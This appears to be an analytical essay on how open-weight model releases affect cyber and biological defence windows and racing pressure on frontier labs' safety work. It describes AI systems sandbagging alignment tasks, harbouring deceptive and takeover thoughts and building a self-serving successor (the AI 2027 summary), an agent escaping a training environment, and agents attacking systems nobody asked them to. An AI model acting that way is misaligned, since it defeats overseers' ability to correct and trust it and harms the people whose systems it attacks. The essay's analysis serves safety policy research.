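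The first part can be longer than the public lag, because a company can give defenders a model before selling it. The second part depends on the defender. A browser that updates itself every week can install a fix quickly, while a hospital or power company with old equipment may need months or years.

The best example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders who got access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox that April, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

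Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), delayed releasing the weights by two weeks. The window was therefore about four and a half months, or about six if EconoTimes' later date for the weights is correct. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, so earlier access for partners could have added up to six weeks.

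Fasano and colleagues say that models similarly capable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself, but less well. Barry puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models. In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws. This proves little if Fable 5 passed its hacking requests to an older model, as it does for the public. Open-weight models probably still lacked the full abilities of Mythos Preview in December 2026.

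In that time, defenders should search their most important software with the best model they can get, and install the fixes before the open equivalent comes out. Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them to users faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, so a fix that appears just after one release can be public for almost seven days before users get it. GLM-5.3 needed two days at most, which leaves an attacker five days or more.

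Secrecy offers only limited protection. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update. But the repaired code is public. Closed-source software is losing its protection too, because AI is getting better at reconstructing source code from compiled programs. Anthropic showed that Mythos could find attacks on Windows this way.

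Many defenders get no early access because they are not among the selected partners. Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI makes this argument for open release, saying that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced tools, instead of a few companies controlling them. This is a fair criticism of how Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues accept that open models help defenders too. But when weights come out, small defenders and criminals get them on the same day, and a criminal needs only one unrepaired flaw. Wider early access to a closed model would help small teams without arming criminals at the same time.

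### Why biology needs a different window

Software defenders can repair a flaw once and copy the repair to millions of machines. Medicine is much slower. The first Covid-19 vaccines won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, a record, and most of the world's population waited longer for a dose. Eleven months is longer than any open-weight lag that researchers measured in 2026.

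Early access to a closed model also helps defenders less against biological attacks than against cyberattacks. A security team can use Mythos to find flaws in its own program, but nobody can make vaccines in advance against every pathogen that a future open model might help someone create. Defenders have to prepare for an unknown disease with measures such as protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and monitoring that detects outbreaks early. These take years to put in place, so governments can't wait until a closed model shows a dangerous ability. Wallace and colleagues called for broader investment in such defences because they thought even small open models might reach the High level.

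Defenders have more time to respond to biological threats than to cyberattacks. An attacker can use a hacking model within hours of downloading it, but someone planning a biological weapon must still find materials and do difficult laboratory work, and police may notice these preparations. This advantage shrinks if models get better at correcting laboratory mistakes, the skill in which the retrained gpt-oss still trailed experts.

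| | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Time from download to attack | Hours to days in Epoch's test | Probably months, with physical work |
| Main defence | Repair the software | Detection, protective equipment, vaccines |
| Time to deploy the defence | Days to years, depending on the system | Eleven months for a record-fast vaccine; years for general preparations |
| What early access to a closed model gives defenders | A list of flaws to repair | Better planning, but no specific cure |
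| Strongest evidence so far | Working attacks on six Firefox versions | Novices with AI 4.16 times as accurate, at a computer |

Open-weight models with dangerous biology capabilities may already be public. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. If open models trailed it by ten months, the longest lag in Ihle's study, an open equivalent would have arrived in May 2026. The concern assumes that open models keep pace in biology and that OpenAI's classification reflected real danger, not just caution. Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by July 2025, but they warned against treating that as proof of safety.

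## Whether close followers push the leader to cut safety work

A leading laboratory can use its lead for safety work. If its nearest rival is six months behind, it can pause for a few months to check whether its newest model is trustworthy and still come first. If the rival is two months behind, the leader would probably lose first place by pausing that long. A close follower therefore makes it harder for the leader to be cautious and stay ahead, even if the follower never does anything dangerous.

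A close race is a much bigger obstacle to a long pause than to routine safety checks, because a pause uses up the lead much faster. OpenAI already runs a 20 percent computing overhead for safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Under Gan's rule that doubling the speed takes four times the research chips, a laboratory that gave up a fifth of its research chips would slow by about 11 percent. An equally well-equipped rival that did no monitoring would then need 19 months to close a two-month gap. If the leader stopped completely, the rival would close the gap in two months, or somewhat longer if it had been learning from the leader.

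Extra time also helps only if researchers can use it. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But a year or two is longer than any laboratory's lead in 2026.

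### The vote on Agent-4

*AI 2027* describes a laboratory that needs more time than its lead allows. In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. It does better on some alignment tasks when they add noise to it, as if it had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect frequent thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and "DeepCent is just two months behind".

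A whistleblower leaks the team's memo in October, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on an AI they can't trust. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

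In the race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the document that describes how its models should behave and does a little retraining, which removes the warning signs but doesn't fix the problem. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4.

The two-month figure slightly understates how much time the committee has. By the scenario's dates, DeepCent moves about two-thirds as fast as OpenBrain, so it would need about three months to catch up. With Agent-3's help, OpenBrain was making algorithmic progress about 25 times as fast as people could alone. At that rate, three months would bring more than six years' worth of human progress, but safety research would not speed up that much. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers with access to the project. Copies of Agent-3 can run their experiments quickly,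 but the researchers can't trust it to tell a real solution from one that only looks right, so human judgment limits the work.

The committee also dismisses a treaty rather quickly. Earlier in the story, China fears losing the race and approaches American diplomats about arms control, without success. When the follower is close, both sides have a reason to consider such a deal, because each can see that the other might win.

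In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain has the same evidence and the same two-month lead as in the race ending, but it slows down. The government makes this easier by giving OpenBrain most of its American competitors' computing power. So in AI 2027, a close follower makes a reckless decision more likely but doesn't force it.

DeepCent publishes no model weights in either ending, so the pressure to cut safety work comes entirely from a closed rival. The only open-weight model in the story helps prompt the release of Agent-1, and AI 2027 doesn't suggest that OpenBrain skipped any safety work to release it.

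### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this problem into a small mathematical model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins, where

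score = c − s

The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Dropping every precaution gains a team at most 1 point, so the maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.

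Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the best team is ahead of the second by a distance Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. That would give it an expected value of just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than s × (1 − e), so the leader can win with a safety level of at most

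s = Δ ÷ e

and with complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With the highest enmity, a lead of 0.6 produces a 40 percent risk of disaster. If the follower closes to 0.1, the risk rises to 90 percent. The leader wins both times, but in the second case it has thrown away nearly all its precautions to do so. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level at any given lead, up to the maximum of 1.

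Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and when each team knows only its own. The table applies their formulas to teams with the highest enmity and with µ = 2, meaning that skill can differ by up to twice the gain from taking no precautions.

| What the teams know | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
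| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make disaster more likely in every row, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters enough, adding teams makes the race safer. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The race is usually more dangerous when teams know their relative positions. Teams that don't know where they stand all choose the same moderate level of safety, but a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

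In the model, the first rival adds the most risk. A team with no competitors takes full precautions, and adding a second team raises the risk to 42 percent. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that DeepSeek had joined three to five American companies able to build frontier or near-frontier models. Going from four teams to five in the model raises the risk from 61 to 67 percent.

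The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because the model simplifies a great deal. Each team chooses its safety level once, the winner takes everything, and no team learns from another. Real laboratories can also take precautions that don't slow them down. But the model is still relevant to open weights because it predicts that when the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so a third or fourth team has no effect on it unless that team moves into second place.

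### When the follower publishes its weights

Publishing weights could reduce both the lead and the enmity between teams. Published models help weaker developers improve, which tends to shorten the lead. They may also reduce enmity, since losing the race is less painful if the losers can use much of what the winner built. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. Because the leader's safety is the lead divided by enmity (Δ ÷ e), publication makes the race safer only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the lead. If the lead halves and enmity falls by a quarter, the leader cuts its precautions by a third.

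Which effect is larger depends on what the leader is racing for. If it wants revenue, a free equivalent makes its product less valuable within months, so it has a reason to start selling early. For example, if a company expects a free equivalent eight months after it builds a model, extending testing from two months to four shortens its period of sales without that competition from six months to four.

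This calculation assumes that followers improve at the same rate whether or not the leader releases its model. But followers that learn mainly through distillation can't start distilling until the leader's product goes on sale. Testing then delays the leader's income but doesn't shorten the period in which it has no free competitor. These followers therefore put less pressure on the leader to cut testing than a rival with its own research does.

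A leader racing for military or political dominance has less to fear from a follower that publishes everything than from a secretive one, but only if the follower keeps publishing once it is ahead. The leader can't count on that. If the follower did keep publishing, a laboratory that paused and fell behind could download the new leader's model and resume from there. OpenBrain's committee could have used this as an argument for slowing down if DeepCent had been an open developer. However, Moonshot's founder has said that open-sourcing a leading model would probably be irrational, and a government that had just won the race would have even less reason to do so. The Chinese project in *AI 2027* also does not release the model it steals.

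Open-weight followers can also make caution seem pointless. If a model with dangerous hacking skills will be free to download in six months, a company may see little reason to lose customers by restricting its own. This argument has some force for safeguards against misuse, but a six-month delay still gives defenders time to fix their software.

The possibility of a follower later publishing a similar model is a much weaker reason to continue when the risk is that an AI will act against its makers. Copies of Agent-4 are running OpenBrain's research and handling the company's security, and stopping them would remove that danger whatever a follower did. The committee had to decide about this kind of risk, so a rival's plan to release its weights would have given it no reason to continue beyond the fact that the rival was close behind.

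### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies have written the argument from futility into their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

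The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. If another company passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because doing so would add little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge that risk and press the American government to regulate. Google DeepMind described some of the safeguards in its February 2025 framework as recommendations for the whole industry, since they protect society only if everyone adopts them.

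None of these provisions applies only to open-weight rivals, but those rivals meet the conditions most easily. A closed developer can prove that its safeguards are comparable, whereas users can remove most of an open model's safeguards after downloading it. Any open-weight model that crosses a danger threshold could therefore count as a release without comparable safeguards. At the lags measured in 2026, an open-weight model would match a closed model's hacking ability four to seven months later. In principle, a company could use this reasoning to relax its protections for each generation of models.

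OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent that. The hardest condition to satisfy is probably the judgment about overall risk, because a stronger or more convenient closed model can still add to the danger from a free one. GLM-5.3, for example, still trails Claude Mythos Preview in hacking. A company that cited GLM-5.3 to justify removing the limits on a stronger model would be going beyond the provision's purpose.

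### How the laboratories responded to R1

DeepSeek's R1 is the best test of whether an open release makes leaders hurry, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it did. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, he called it an impressive model, welcomed the competition and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

OpenAI's next releases show little sign of hurrying. In December it had planned to launch o3-mini, a small reasoning model, around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1, Altman thanked outside safety researchers for testing the model and said it would ship in a couple of weeks. OpenAI released it on 31 January and let people use it for free. The full o3 was supposed to follow soon afterwards but came out on 16 April, almost three months after R1.

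OpenAI's research agent, deep research, is a more plausible example of haste. OpenAI began selling it on 2 February and published its safety report more than three weeks later, though the company said it had tested the system before launch. OpenAI also began to show users more of its models' reasoning, and Altman conceded that the company needed a different approach to open source. R1 clearly affected OpenAI's prices, its product design and eventually its decision to publish gpt-oss, but an effect on safety testing is much harder to find.

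Stronger evidence of shortened testing came that April, when the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. Some testers had only days to evaluate o3, compared with several months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That may be partly true, since a company can run many tests at once, but testers also need time to notice problems that nobody has written a test for. The newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI as rivals, of which only Meta was publishing the weights of its main models at the time.

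Amodei responded to R1 by defending export controls. He told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had not surprised Anthropic, which had considered it China's most capable developer for over a year. He was concerned with how close a Chinese company had come and gave little weight to its decision to publish.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, one day after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, employees of frontier companies released a letter called Pacing the Frontier. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories cited intense competitive pressure and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI had called in June for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary,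 according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

The racing model suggests that worried competitors would behave this way, because each does badly if it slows down alone, even though all would do better if they slowed down together. Armstrong and colleagues say coordination could let teams agree to move away from the equilibrium that competition produces.

Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for acting. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face. He proposes three steps:

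- Companies give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach a verifiable agreement with authoritarian ones.

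Amodei says that companies could do this without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added a proposal for legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejects a complete halt, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they have slowed down at times without an agreement. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped from a training environment, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic also disclosed a training delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. These are the companies'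 own accounts, and both benefit from seeming responsible. But they are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that close followers push the leader to cut safety work, since the best open-weight models were then only a few months behind.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise those limits only when safeguards are adequate. OpenAI argues that shared rules would stop cautious laboratories from being left behind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also defends competition on the grounds that it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

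One proposal is to measure progress by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who admitted that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer idea of where it stands but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. In the racing model, such disclosure usually makes things worse, but that result assumes the teams can't use the information to reach an agreement.

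Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. This is a serious weakness in a limit based on perplexity, because a fast follower could respect the limit and still make its model much stronger. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, so a limit based on that model's perplexity would have treated them alike, although R1 scored twice as high as V3 on contest mathematics.

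### What the proposals mean for open-weight developers

Amodei set out his view of open weights in July, after American officials had discussed banning Chinese models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that hadn't signed that month's industry letter defending open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

In Anthropic's statement, Amodei says the company has never asked for a ban. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. He has this fear whether or not the government publishes its models, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for the army and security services. He calls the open weights of Chinese companies accused of distillation "far less relevant" than the state behind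 them. His second concern is misuse and loss of control, where he accepts that open models may be riskier. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says these would have to be global and include China.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best released models. Leading laboratories typically hold models for two to four months before release, so Moonshot is five to seven months behind the best internal models. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs about a year to catch a leader that stops completely. If all the American laboratories stopped together, they would therefore have about a year before Moonshot caught up, the lower end of what Amodei says he wants. To get two years, they would need either a longer lead, which he hopes to obtain through export controls and action against distillation, or a Chinese agreement to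 slow down too.

If the leaders slowed down, followers that learn from them would also slow down, but they would not stop. During the pause, Chinese companies could publish models that matched those American companies were still testing. The American companies would then lose customers to free models for as long as they kept to their joint agreement, and they might start looking for reasons to resume.

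Loke and Casper suggest starting with open weights, which each side can test for itself. This would help only in part, because testing published models wouldn't reveal a stronger one that the developer had kept back. So an agreement would still need inspectors, even inside companies that publish most of their work.

### Open followers or closed rivals

Most of the pressure on safety work in 2025 and 2026 seems to have come from closed rivals. In December 2026, the companies immediately behind the leader were other closed American laboratories, and in the racing model the runner-up determines how much safety work the leader can do without being overtaken. Reports about shortened testing mostly named closed competitors. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its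 agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these measurements to change if laboratories coordinate on pacing, which implies that competition is affecting them now.

China adds to that pressure. Open and closed rivals are hard to separate there, because the Chinese companies closest to the frontier mostly publish their weights. But how close a Chinese developer is matters more to the race than whether it publishes. Amodei's argument against a halt is about who builds powerful AI first, so it would be just as strong if Moonshot stopped publishing but stayed equally close, and far weaker if Moonshot kept publishing but fell two years behind.

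A Chinese company that publishes its model weights can reach American customers who distrust Chinese servers, so it can put commercial pressure on competitors more easily than a closed Chinese company could. As last year's capabilities get cheaper, closed companies depend more on having something newer to sell. R1 led OpenAI to promise earlier releases, and Kimi K3 set off a political campaign within days. Neither event produced clear evidence that a company had skipped a safety test because of an open model.

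If open followers were shortening safety work, companies would hold their models for less time before release after a strong open model came out, and the change would be largest for products that a free model could replace. A forecaster could check for this in the dates, but the few holding times that companies have disclosed don't show it.
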